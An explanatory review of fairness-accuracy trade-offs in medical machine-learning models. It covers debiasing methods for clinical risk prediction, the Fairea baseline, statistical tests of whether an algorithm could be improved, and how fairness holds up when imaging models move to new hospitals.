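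Sometimes it is better to change what the model predicts. *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* describes a system that estimated patients' care needs from insurance claims. The system treated past healthcare costs as a measure of health, so it underestimated Black patients' needs and gave them less access to care. Adding more Black patients to the training data would only have helped the model predict their costs more precisely. When researchers used a label that also included health outcomes, the bias fell by 84%.

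## Hospital-record models: how large the cost is and how to test for it

In studies of hospital records, enforcing fairness has led to anything from almost no loss of accuracy to a loss in nearly every group. Much of the difference comes from how strict a fairness criterion the researchers enforced and how they measured the result. Researchers have also developed a statistical test of whether a hospital could replace its current algorithm with one that is both fairer and more accurate.

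Most of these models predict outcomes such as death, readmission or admission to a ward rather than diagnose disease, so sensitivity here means the share of those outcomes that a model predicts. Some of the outcomes are decisions by doctors, and a model that predicts those decisions well will repeat any mistakes in them.

### Penalties that lowered performance

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks on records from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), a US insurance database (8.1 million) and the intensive-care collection MIMIC-III (26,170). The networks predicted outcomes including death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. The study covered 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and sensitive attribute (age, sex or ethnicity).

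For each combination, they added an unfairness penalty to the training objective, as in the chest X-ray benchmark. They tried six penalties, two each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, at ten strengths from 0.001 to 10. For each of these criteria, one penalty compared the groups' average scores and the other compared their full score distributions.

With few exceptions, each increase in an equal-opportunity or equalised-odds penalty made the model perform worse in every group, and calibration generally got worse too. In one case, predicting readmission at Stanford with sex as the attribute, the strongest penalty increased the disparity it targeted. The measure of unequal scores among readmitted patients rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

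The demographic-parity penalties had more varied effects, and some groups gained. For Black patients at Stanford, the AUROC for readmission rose from 0.66, the lowest of any ethnic group, to 0.69. This gain is surprising because demographic parity is so poorly suited to clinical prediction. It may be partly chance, since the test set contained only about 780 Black patients, roughly 45 of whom were readmitted within 30 days.

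Pfohl and colleagues warn that using penalties to enforce fairness may exaggerate the resulting loss of performance. A constraint that sets a fixed limit on the disparity might meet the same fairness criterion with a smaller loss.

### Emergency admissions with almost no loss

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite result in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*. Their models predict early in an emergency visit whether the patient will need a hospital bed, so that staff can start looking for one. The data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital. They defined groups by both ethnicity and gender, such as Asian women.

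They tested two methods. One is multicalibration, a form of post-processing that sorts each group's patients into bands by predicted risk, then compares each band's average prediction with the share of its patients whom doctors admitted. If Asian women in one band have an average prediction of 25% but doctors admitted 31% of them, the method raises their predictions. It repeats this until no band is off by more than one percentage point, ignoring any band with less than 0.1% of the patients.

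The other method, fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation (FOMO), treats overall balanced accuracy and the highest rate of missed admissions in any group as separate objectives during training. As with minimax fairness, making predictions worse for the better-served groups does not improve the fairness objective.

| Measure, averaged over groups | Hospital | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
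|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (multicalibration) | Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| | Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| Missed admissions (FOMO) | Beth Israel Deaconess | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| | Boston Children's | 10.8% | 10.2% |

Both methods kept the average AUROC within 0.01 of the ordinary model's at both hospitals. The only clear loss was at the children's hospital, where FOMO lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 0.64. This curve plots precision, the share of flagged patients whom doctors admit, against sensitivity at every threshold.

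Mistakes at the top of the ranking affect this measure more than they affect the AUROC. Suppose doctors admit 163 of 1,000 children, including 18 of the 20 with the highest scores. If four children who went home replace four admitted children in the top 20, precision in the top 20 falls from 90% to 70%, but the AUROC falls by at most half a point. At the children's hospital, the loss occurred only at very high thresholds, where the model flags few patients. Precision was almost unchanged at thresholds that catch more than half of admissions.

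### Why the results differ

To fully meet the target set by the equalised-odds penalties, a model needs the same ROC curve in every group. The ordinary readmission model at Stanford had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients and 0.80 for the best-served ethnic group, so a network that can't raise the lower figure has to reduce the higher one. Calibration doesn't require equal ROC curves. Moving a prediction from 25% towards a true frequency of 31% makes it more accurate, so there is little reason to expect calibration to reduce accuracy.

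Lett and colleagues also changed their models less than Pfohl and colleagues did. FOMO lowered the average rate of missed admissions by 1.7 points at one hospital and 0.6 at the other, whereas Pfohl and colleagues increased their penalties until the largest was ten thousand times the smallest. Small corrections mostly affect borderline patients, so they should reduce accuracy only slightly, as Menon and Williamson's formula implies.

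The methods also differ. A network can reduce a penalty on unequal scores by giving all patients similar scores, which probably damaged the chest X-ray models. FOMO doesn't reward this, because a model that can't tell patients apart has poor balanced accuracy.

Finally, the emergency study mainly measured performance by AUROC over all patients, which barely changes when results change for a small group. AUROC also stays the same if a hospital lowers the threshold, which reduces missed admissions but adds false alarms. The main results include each group's missed admissions but not its false alarms, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from flagging more patients. Pfohl and colleagues measured performance within each group, which makes losses easier to detect.

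Modest corrections therefore seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, while forcing whole distributions of scores to match reduces it a lot. But even modest corrections depend on the recorded outcome. At Beth Israel Deaconess, 39% of White patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients' visits. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this gap. If doctors also sent home some Black patients who needed admission, those decisions would count as correct, and neither method would detect the error.

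### Fairea, a baseline for judging the loss

Even a worthless method can narrow a gap, as the coin-toss example showed, so a developer needs to check whether a method does better than that. Hort, Zhang and colleagues presented a way to do this, called Fairea, at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2021. It deliberately degrades the original model and uses the results as a baseline.

1. Measure the original model's performance and the gap between groups.
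2. Overwrite a random 10% of its predictions with one fixed answer, such as "healthy", and measure both again.
3. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same answer and the gap disappears.
4. Plot performance against the gap and join the points to form a baseline.
5. Plot the debiased model on the same graph and see which of five regions it falls in.

| Region | Gap between groups | Performance |
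|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Smaller | Better than the original |
| Good trade-off | Smaller | Worse than the original, but better than the baseline |
| Poor trade-off | Smaller | Worse than the baseline |
| Inverted | Larger | Better than the original |
| Lose-lose | Larger | Worse than the original |

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) also measures how good the trade-off is by the area between a method's result and the baseline, which makes methods within a region easier to compare.

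In the example with 2,000 patients, the original classifier has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 70% in group B, with a specificity of 90% in both. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, and the sensitivity gap between groups is 20 points. Overwriting half of the predictions with "healthy" lowers balanced accuracy to 67.5% and the gap to 10 points. Overwriting all of them lowers balanced accuracy to 50% and the gap to zero.

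Raising group B's sensitivity to 90% closes the gap and gives a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, so it counts as win-win. Lowering group A's sensitivity to 70% also closes the gap, with a balanced accuracy of 80%. This counts as a good trade-off under Fairea because 80% is far above the baseline of 50%, even though 20 more ill patients are missed and nobody is helped. A "good" rating means only that the method beat random overwriting, which is a weak standard.

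The choice of performance measure can also change which Fairea region a method falls in. If the developer uses overall accuracy instead, replacing every prediction with "healthy" raises it from 89% to 90%, because 90% of the patients are healthy. Levelling down (88%) and levelling up (85.5%) then both count as poor trade-offs. A Fairea plot based on overall accuracy is therefore close to useless for an uncommon disease.

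### Seven ways to adjust a finished model

The 2022 study of bias mitigation covered 17 methods but only one medical dataset. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) used four: one each on diabetes, heart disease and depression, and a survey of medical spending. The first three involve predicting whether a person has a disease, which is closer to diagnosis than predicting readmission is. The 2025 study also used four non-medical datasets and some artificial data, and tested each method on three types of model.

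Post-processing is attractive to hospitals because they can apply it to a model they have bought without retraining it or seeing the original training data. The table shows average results on real data. Performance is measured by balanced accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

| Method | How it changes the outputs | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Flips the least certain predictions, in favour of the worse-served group | Narrower gaps, little loss of performance |
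| PSTA | Adjusts the worse-served group's threshold to bring its sensitivity into line with everyone's | Narrower gaps, little loss |
| Equalised odds post-processing | Sets thresholds for each group to equalise both error rates | Much narrower gaps, larger loss |
| GSTAR | Learns a threshold for each group from the distribution of its scores | Much narrower gaps, larger loss |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Adjusts scores to equalise rates of missed disease | No narrower gap in sensitivity, moderate loss |
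| FACT | Flips predictions using each group's counts of correct and incorrect answers | Wider gaps, large loss |
| Multiaccuracy boost | Looks for patterns in the model's errors and corrects them, without using the group | Narrower gaps, severe loss in medical data |

Two of the seven methods offered a reasonable compromise, and two failed to narrow the gap in sensitivity at all. The F1 score fell with every method. Losses were generally larger in medical data than in other data, probably because the diseases were rarer and some groups were very small. GSTAR performed worst when the worse-served group was small, because it has to estimate the distribution of that group's scores.

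Dang and colleagues also applied Fairea, but added a minimum performance for healthcare, set at 90% of the original. They suggest that high-stakes uses may need a minimum closer to 99%. In the 2,000-patient example, the levelled-down model would meet a 90% minimum, which requires a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, but not a 99% minimum, which requires 84.2%.

By this standard, equalised odds post-processing and calibrated equalised odds did best when the disease was rare and the worse-served group was small. This result is hard to reconcile with the poor average results for calibrated equalised odds. The evidence for it is also limited, because the only medical data in that category were the depression records, with groups defined by age and by ethnicity.

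None of the measures in the comparison shows each group's results separately, so a method could have narrowed the gap by making results worse for the better-served group without anyone noticing. Reject option classification partly does this by design, because it changes that group's borderline positive predictions to negative, which can mean missing disease that the original model had found.

#### Effects on other groups

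Closing a gap for one attribute sometimes widened it for another. Reject option classification increased the equalised-odds gap for an untreated attribute in 36% of cases, and PSTA did so in 18%. For example, a developer might lower the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.4 to detect more disease. The additional women flagged are those with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. If most of them are white, white patients benefit more than others, and the gap between ethnic groups can grow.

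Large side effects of this kind were more common in the medical datasets. Dang and colleagues suggest this is because sensitive attributes were more often negatively correlated in those datasets, meaning that patients in the worse-served group for one attribute tended to be in the better-served group for another. A hospital that adjusts thresholds by sex should therefore also check the results by age and ethnicity.

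#### When post-processing overstates the cost

Post-processing a model for fairness may lose more accuracy than necessary. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites a 2017 proof that adjusting a finished model to meet equalised odds can't achieve the best possible accuracy. Setting a separate threshold for each group would be the best way to enforce demographic parity if the model's scores were patients' true risks, but they are only estimates.

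Building fairness into training can reduce the loss of accuracy, but a developer has to retrain the model for every new level of fairness. Sakata and Fukuchi instead train a network once and then adjust its thresholds to set the level of fairness. The training places more people close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, so that accuracy recovers quickly when a developer relaxes the fairness requirement. In their tests, this consistently beat ordinary post-processing and was competitive with methods that build fairness into training. They measured fairness by demographic parity, though, so the result may not hold when fairness is measured by missed disease.

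### Testing whether an existing algorithm could be better

The best-known case of bias in a hospital algorithm came more from the wrong label than from a trade-off. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied the commercial algorithm, mentioned earlier, that a large academic hospital used to choose patients with complex health needs for an extra-care programme. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% got a place automatically. The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs.

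Suppose two patients each have six chronic illnesses, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. The Black patients the real algorithm enrolled had about 6.5 active chronic illnesses in the following year, compared with 5.1 for the White patients. This suggests that Black patients generally had to be sicker to be enrolled.

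*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the hospital's data to demonstrate a general test. The test is partly motivated by US law, which in many settings lets an organisation keep a policy that harms one group more than another if the policy is necessary for a legitimate aim. That defence fails if a less discriminatory policy would serve the same aim.

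For each group g, they measured

U_g = average number of chronic illnesses in the following year among enrolled patients in group g.

An algorithm is more accurate if it raises U_g for both groups, and fairer if it narrows the difference in U_g between them. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm can do both, so rejecting it would be evidence that one can.

1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
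2. Use one half to train a candidate. Auerbach and colleagues trained a model to predict illnesses instead of costs, and enrolled the top 3%.
3. Use the other half to compare the candidate with the existing algorithm. Calculate a p-value for each of the three improvements (accuracy for each group, and the gap) and keep the largest, because all three have to hold.
4. Repeat with new random splits, seven in total.
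5. Take the median of the seven p-values. For a test at the 5% level, conclude that improvement is possible only if the median is below 0.025.

Repeating the split makes the test harder to manipulate. An analyst who wanted a positive result could keep trying single splits and report the best one. If the splits were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would exceed 50% after 14 attempts. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median is more resistant to this, given enough splits. Seven are enough if the splits are independent, but real splits reuse the same patients, so the number needed could be different.

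The data covered 48,784 patients, 5,582 of them Black. The table gives averages over the seven splits.

| | Existing algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the hospital could have had a fairer and more accurate algorithm. Auerbach and colleagues then raised the improvement the test required. They could still conclude that a 64% smaller gap was possible with no loss of accuracy for either group, and, separately, that accuracy could rise by up to 9% for both groups without widening the gap.

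The test gave no evidence that a fairer algorithm could be equally accurate when they instead defined accuracy as the healthcare costs of enrolled patients, which is closer to what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. One might still exist, since the candidate was still trained to predict illness and a different candidate might have passed. But the result shows how much the apparent trade-off can depend on the label. A hospital might have had a defence for the disparity if it wanted to find expensive patients, but not if it wanted to find sick ones.

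The measure covers only the patients who get a place, so a group's average could rise because the algorithm enrolled fewer of its members and chose only the sickest. That probably didn't happen here, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting health needs made the proportions of Black and White patients in the programme more equal. But with places fixed at 3%, some patients must lose theirs even when the averages improve for both groups. These are most likely people with high costs but fewer illnesses.

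A positive result is also of little use for predicting what happens after the hospital switches to the better algorithm. Narrowing the remaining gap might well reduce accuracy, and measuring by how much requires a different kind of estimate.

### Estimating the trade-off from few patients

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how accurately a developer can estimate that remaining trade-off. Their frontier is the set of models for which nobody can reduce either group's error, or the gap between the groups' errors, without increasing one of the others. They analyse the case where a single linear model has to serve two groups. When the fairest model lies between the two groups' own best models, each point on the frontier minimises

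λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the groups' average errors and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on group 1.

Finding the frontier exactly would take unlimited data. With a limited sample, the worst-case distance between the model a developer gets and the one they wanted shrinks roughly in line with

1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in each group. With 10,000 patients in one group and 100 in the other, the sum is 0.110. Another 10,000 patients in the larger group would reduce it only to 0.107, but another 100 in the smaller group would reduce it to 0.081. (This ignores constants that depend on the data, so it is only a rough guide.)

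Limited data always raise the weighted total of the two groups' errors, but they can by chance lower one group's error while raising the other's. A developer may therefore end up with a different balance between the groups from the one they chose. In simulations, the fitted models drifted towards the middle of the frontier, so a developer who wanted to favour one group strongly would favour it less than intended.

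Fallah and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed data-collection budget between two groups. If the developer already knows how patients' characteristics vary within each group, more of the sample should come from the group with the higher weight, more variable characteristics or noisier outcomes. If the developer doesn't know this, and the same characteristics predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, the sample should be split more evenly. The experiments used only artificial data, but the theory suggests that similar distortions affect logistic regression, which is common in medicine.

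Small groups also make the measured gaps in sensitivity less reliable when a developer tests the finished model. Suppose eight groups each have 40 ill patients in the test set, and the model's true sensitivity is 80% in all of them. Each measured sensitivity has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will average about 18 points, even though the true gap is zero. With 4,000 ill patients in each group, it would average less than 2 points. A study that divides patients into many small groups will tend to find large gaps, and some of them will shrink in the next sample even if the developer changes nothing.

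An extreme case comes from the emergency-admissions study, where the children's hospital recorded 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, 11 of which ended in admission. Among non-Hispanic male patients in this group, missed admissions fell from 13.4% when the researchers debiased by ethnicity and gender separately to 10.3% (95% interval 0% to 29.3%) when they combined the two. Lett and colleagues report the improvement as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but they tested it over 100 random splits of the same visits. The test therefore shows that the improvement was fairly consistent within those data, but it is much weaker evidence about new patients.

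To measure a gap in sensitivity between two groups to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 490 patients with the outcome in each group, if sensitivity is around 80%. At Stanford, where 5.8% of Black patients returned within 30 days, that would require a test set of about 8,400 Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues had 7,813 Black patients in their whole dataset and set aside a tenth of the data for testing.

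## What happens when a fair model moves to another hospital

Researchers usually test a fairness method on patients from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. A hospital that buys the model will use it on other patients, often with different scanners and different rates of disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of models to test whether fairness carries over to new hospitals. The models that ranked patients best at the original hospitals generally also did so at new ones, but the fairest models often did not remain the fairest.

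### Demographic shortcuts

A neural network trained only to find disease also picks up signs of a patient's age, sex and ethnicity. It can use these signs as shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in the training data but aren't evidence of the disease. If most young patients in the training data are healthy, the network may give an ill 25-year-old a low score because their X-ray looks like a young person's. This shortcut can work well on average at the original hospital but fail wherever age and disease are linked differently.

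Yang and colleagues worked mainly with six collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and repeated their main analyses on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images. On MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, they trained 3,456 models, one for each combination of four labels (No Finding, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points.

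A simple classifier was trained to predict each patient's demographic group from the features in the frozen diagnostic model's last layer before the diagnosis. The classifier's AUROC measured how much demographic information the model encoded.

The fairness gap was the difference in how often a model missed disease in two groups, such as patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. With ordinary training, the gap between these age groups reached 30 percentage points. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.82 for age with the No Finding label, 0.71 for race with fluid around the lungs and 0.59 for sex with a collapsed lung.

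These correlations don't prove that shortcuts caused the gaps. Training methods that remove demographic information change the network in other ways too, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode a patient's age without using it for the diagnosis.

### Locally optimal models and their hidden losses

Several debiasing methods narrowed the fairness gaps with little apparent loss of AUROC. When detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close it while keeping a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues call a model "locally optimal" if it is on the Pareto front of AUROC and fairness gap for data from the same source as its training data.

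This is a better result than in the 2022 chest X-ray benchmark, where equalising error rates made the model worse for every group. However, the benchmark also equalised false alarms, whereas Yang and colleagues looked mainly at missed disease and could pick the best of 216 models for each label and attribute. The AUROC of the worst-served group also did not fall much, so levelling down as severe as in the benchmark seems unlikely.

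But AUROC doesn't measure every loss. For the No Finding label, models with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some conflict is unavoidable when prevalence differs between groups.

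The fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores for both No Finding and fluid around the lungs. In the emergency-admissions study, precision also fell at the children's hospital, while AUROC barely changed.

Narrowing one gap between groups can widen another. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a 2026 audit of pneumonia detection, adversarial training and balanced sampling reduced excess false alarms among women while preserving overall performance. But sensitivity improved more for men than for women, so the gap in missed disease widened.

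### The same models on outside data

Yang and colleagues then tested the MIMIC-CXR models on the other five X-ray collections combined. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the other collections. In three more, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. Fairness on MIMIC-CXR was therefore a reasonable guide to fairness on the other collections in only half of the combinations.

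The correlation between fairness gaps at the original hospital and in outside data ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. Models on the Pareto front at the original hospital were often no longer on it when tested on the outside data.

A gap can appear at a new hospital even if the model had none before. Yang and colleagues split the outside gap into parts:

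outside gap = home gap + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error.

One model, trained on CheXpert to recognise healthy X-rays, missed disease almost equally often in women and men, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. When the model was applied to MIMIC-CXR, the gap grew to 3.2 points because the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

About 15% of MIMIC-CXR images show an enlarged heart, compared with 2.5% in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Labelling methods also differ between collections. Radiologists annotated the Vietnamese images directly, whereas a program extracted the MIMIC-CXR labels from written reports. Yang and colleagues also chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, and two groups with equal sensitivity at one threshold can have unequal sensitivity at another. Some of the lost fairness may therefore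 come from the labels or the threshold.

#### Choosing a model for somewhere else

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the original dataset. They considered models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary model's. For each method, they measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was on outside data than the smallest gap available, and averaged the results over 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute.

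Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the hospital where it was trained. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of demographic information did best.

The reported p-value for comparing the two rules is about 10⁻⁹³, which greatly exaggerates the evidence. A comparison of 42 settings can't produce a p-value that small. It evidently comes from 1,000 resamples of the same results, and taking more resamples would make it even smaller. The ranking seems consistent within these data, but it may not hold for other diseases or hospitals.

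The rule may also have worked simply because the amount of encoding is a steadier measurement than the fairness gap. Missed disease depends only on the ill patients in each group, while every patient helps to show how much a model encodes. With up to 216 models to choose from, the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital was probably lucky as well as fair, and that luck would not carry over to another hospital.

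Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a model's results for each group after adopting it. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, does not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data.

### The case against removing demographic information

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing every trace of age, sex and ethnicity from a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A developer might try this if models that encode less demographic information are fairer at other hospitals.

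If a network's features have the same distribution in women and men, they can't be used to tell the sexes apart. The scores calculated from them also have the same distribution, so the model flags the same share of each sex, which is called demographic parity. A good breast cancer model doesn't have demographic parity because it flags far more women than men, so its output alone reveals something about a patient's sex.

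If a model satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. For example, if 25% of older patients and 15% of younger ones have an enlarged heart, the error rates must add up to at least 10%. Current X-ray models already make more mistakes than that. The limit rules out a perfect model, but it doesn't show that removal would make today's models much less accurate.

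A developer could instead match the groups' features separately among ill patients and among healthy ones. This allows for differences in prevalence and leads to equalised odds. But if doctors tend to diagnose a disease later in women, ill women will have more severe disease than ill men. Matching their features then means giving similar scores to a severe case in a woman and a milder one in a man. Petersen and colleagues point out that this is unequal treatment, hidden in an earlier stage of the network.

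They also see possible benefits in encoding. A network might learn the physical differences that matter for a disease on a continuous scale, which could suit patients of mixed ethnicity better than a fixed category would.

#### Testing the argument

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) updated the argument with new experiments in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* and now call removal "neither *desirable* nor *sufficient*". The table shows their results for an enlarged heart on CheXpert, after they dropped half of the women's positive cases to create a difference in prevalence. The calibration column shows how much the average over- or underestimation of risk differed between the sexes.

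| Training | AUROC for disease | AUROC for predicting sex | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 13 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| Features matched between the sexes | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1 point | 5 points | 7 points |
| Features matched among the ill and among the healthy | 0.84 | 0.62 | 4 points | 1 point | 5 points |

Both kinds of matching narrowed the gap in error rates and hardly changed AUROC, so the X-ray results are more favorable to removal than the theory is. But calibration got worse, as Yang and colleagues also found. On Dutch census data, by contrast, matching the features between groups lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 5 to 31 points.

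Neither method removed all the information about sex. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods also left some in, and a mild reduction can help where complete removal would do harm. They recommend limiting demographic encoding to what accurate prediction needs, which is closer to Yang and colleagues' position than the papers' titles suggest. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), another success for removal, researchers removed signs of sex and age from CT scan features and could still predict lung cancer risk.

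Parikh and colleagues also prove that equalised odds (equal error rates across groups among the ill and among the healthy) survives a change in prevalence, while demographic parity (flagging the same share of each group) doesn't. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups flags 17% of each if prevalence is 10% in both. At a new hospital where prevalence is 10% in one group and 30% in the other, it flags 17% and 31%, so it still meets equalised odds but no longer meets demographic parity. The proof assumes that scans of ill patients look the same at both hospitals, as do scans of healthy patients. Real datasets rarely meet this condition, which is one reason why equal error rates at the original hospital gave so little assurance of fairness elsewhere in the X-ray tests.

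#### When removal can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, explain how both sides can be right. They assume that a well-trained ordinary model encodes demographic information only if it helps to predict the label in the training data. If new patients follow the same pattern as the training data, that information also helps to predict their labels, so removing it must reduce accuracy. Removing it can improve accuracy only if the new patients follow a different pattern.

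A difference between training and test data is not enough by itself for adversarial removal to help. Jones and colleagues deliberately biased X-ray, skin and eye training data against one group by dropping some cases, corrupting the images or corrupting the labels, then tested the models on unaltered data. Adversarial removal improved accuracy for the harmed group only when the images had been corrupted and a network could easily recognise the group. With the other two kinds of bias it offered little benefit, and where the group was hard to recognise, accuracy fell substantially for both groups.

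A developer seldom knows which kind of bias is present. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that opposing explanations can fit the same training data equally well, and each would require a different remedy.

Developers can also counteract a shortcut without removing anything from the network. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network may recognise the drain instead of the collapse. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others.

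If half of the patients have a collapsed lung, its prevalence is 75% among those with a drain and 25% among those without. Kina and Petersen recalibrate each group's scores to a common prevalence. If that prevalence is 50%, a score of 0.60 for a patient with a drain falls to 0.33 and a score of 0.40 for a patient without one rises to 0.67, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

They tested this on patients for whom the shortcut leads to the wrong diagnosis, such as those with a collapsed lung but no drain. AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must have already encoded real signs of the disease. For patients whose drains matched their diagnosis, AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.73, because much of the earlier performance had come from the drains. The test set had only 100 images, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Age and sex would be easier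 to supply, but unlike a drain, they can be real evidence of disease.

### Dementia scans in three ethnic groups

In *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026) used MRI brain scans to test fairness across populations. The scans came from 9,007 people in the United States, including 6,584 non-Hispanic White, 1,263 African American and 713 Hispanic participants. Their model used the volumes of 144 brain regions to distinguish people with dementia from people with normal cognition.

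Unequal group sizes could not explain the gaps. One test used a subset with 142 ill and 142 healthy people from each group, matched by age and sex, with scans adjusted for differences between sites. A model trained only on White participants still missed dementia about 15 percentage points more often in each of the other two groups.

Their preferred method, RegAlign, combines extra weight on cases that are hard for the model to classify, a few labelled scans from the population it has to adapt to, and a penalty that aligns predictions across populations, separately for ill and healthy people. The table shows results for models trained on all three groups. The White participants' figures and all the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published gaps and balanced accuracies.

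| Participants | Balanced accuracy | Missed dementia | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 84.9% → 85.0% | 11.5% → 10.3% | 18.7% → 19.7% |
| African American | 77.9% → 86.4% | 30.0% → 14.7% | 14.1% → 12.5% |
| Hispanic | 77.7% → 87.8% | 25.9% → 11.1% | 18.8% → 13.3% |

This is levelling up, because missed dementia roughly halved in the two worse-served groups while White participants lost at most a point of specificity. Much of the improvement may be due to the labelled scans, since the competing methods did not use them in the same way. Each test had only about 28 people with dementia per group. Ho and colleagues averaged 100 runs, but the runs reused the same 852 participants.

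They plotted balanced accuracy against the average gap between groups, once for missed dementia and once for false alarms. RegAlign was closest to the ideal of high accuracy and no gap in both plots, on internal and external data alike. The best training population was much less stable:

| Gap to minimise | Best training population, internal test | Best training population, external test |
|---|---|---|
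| Missed dementia | Hispanic only | All groups |
| False alarms | All groups | White only |

A developer relying on the internal results would have picked a different training population from the one that worked best externally, whichever type of error mattered more. The external data included the remaining participants from the original cohorts as well as two separate cohorts, so a completely new hospital might differ even more. Ho and colleagues did not examine calibration, where Yang and colleagues found the clearest losses.

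The disease may also look different across the groups. A smaller left parahippocampal gyrus, a brain region involved in memory, helped predict dementia in White and Hispanic participants but hardly at all in African Americans. Biology, social conditions and differences in how doctors diagnose dementia could all contribute. Whatever the cause, a method that forced the groups' features to match completely could hide a difference needed to predict dementia accurately.

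### Other outside tests from 2025 and 2026

Large general-purpose models have the same problem. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* also tested a chest X-ray model on the Spanish collection, which covers many more findings. The rate of missed findings differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 by more than 20 points for 45 of them. Some findings had little more than 100 images, so the largest gaps are unreliable, but chance can't explain gaps across so many findings.

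Retraining at the new site doesn't always help. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) took a model that predicts prolonged opioid use and tested it on patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, where such use was more common than in the original data. AUROC fell and the gaps between groups widened. Differences in AUROC remained after retraining. Synthetic images also gave mixed results. *FairGen* (2026) reported trade-offs between fairness measures on three outside collections.

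Tests at outside hospitals and comparisons between patient groups are both still uncommon. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None prospectively validated a method for closing these gaps.

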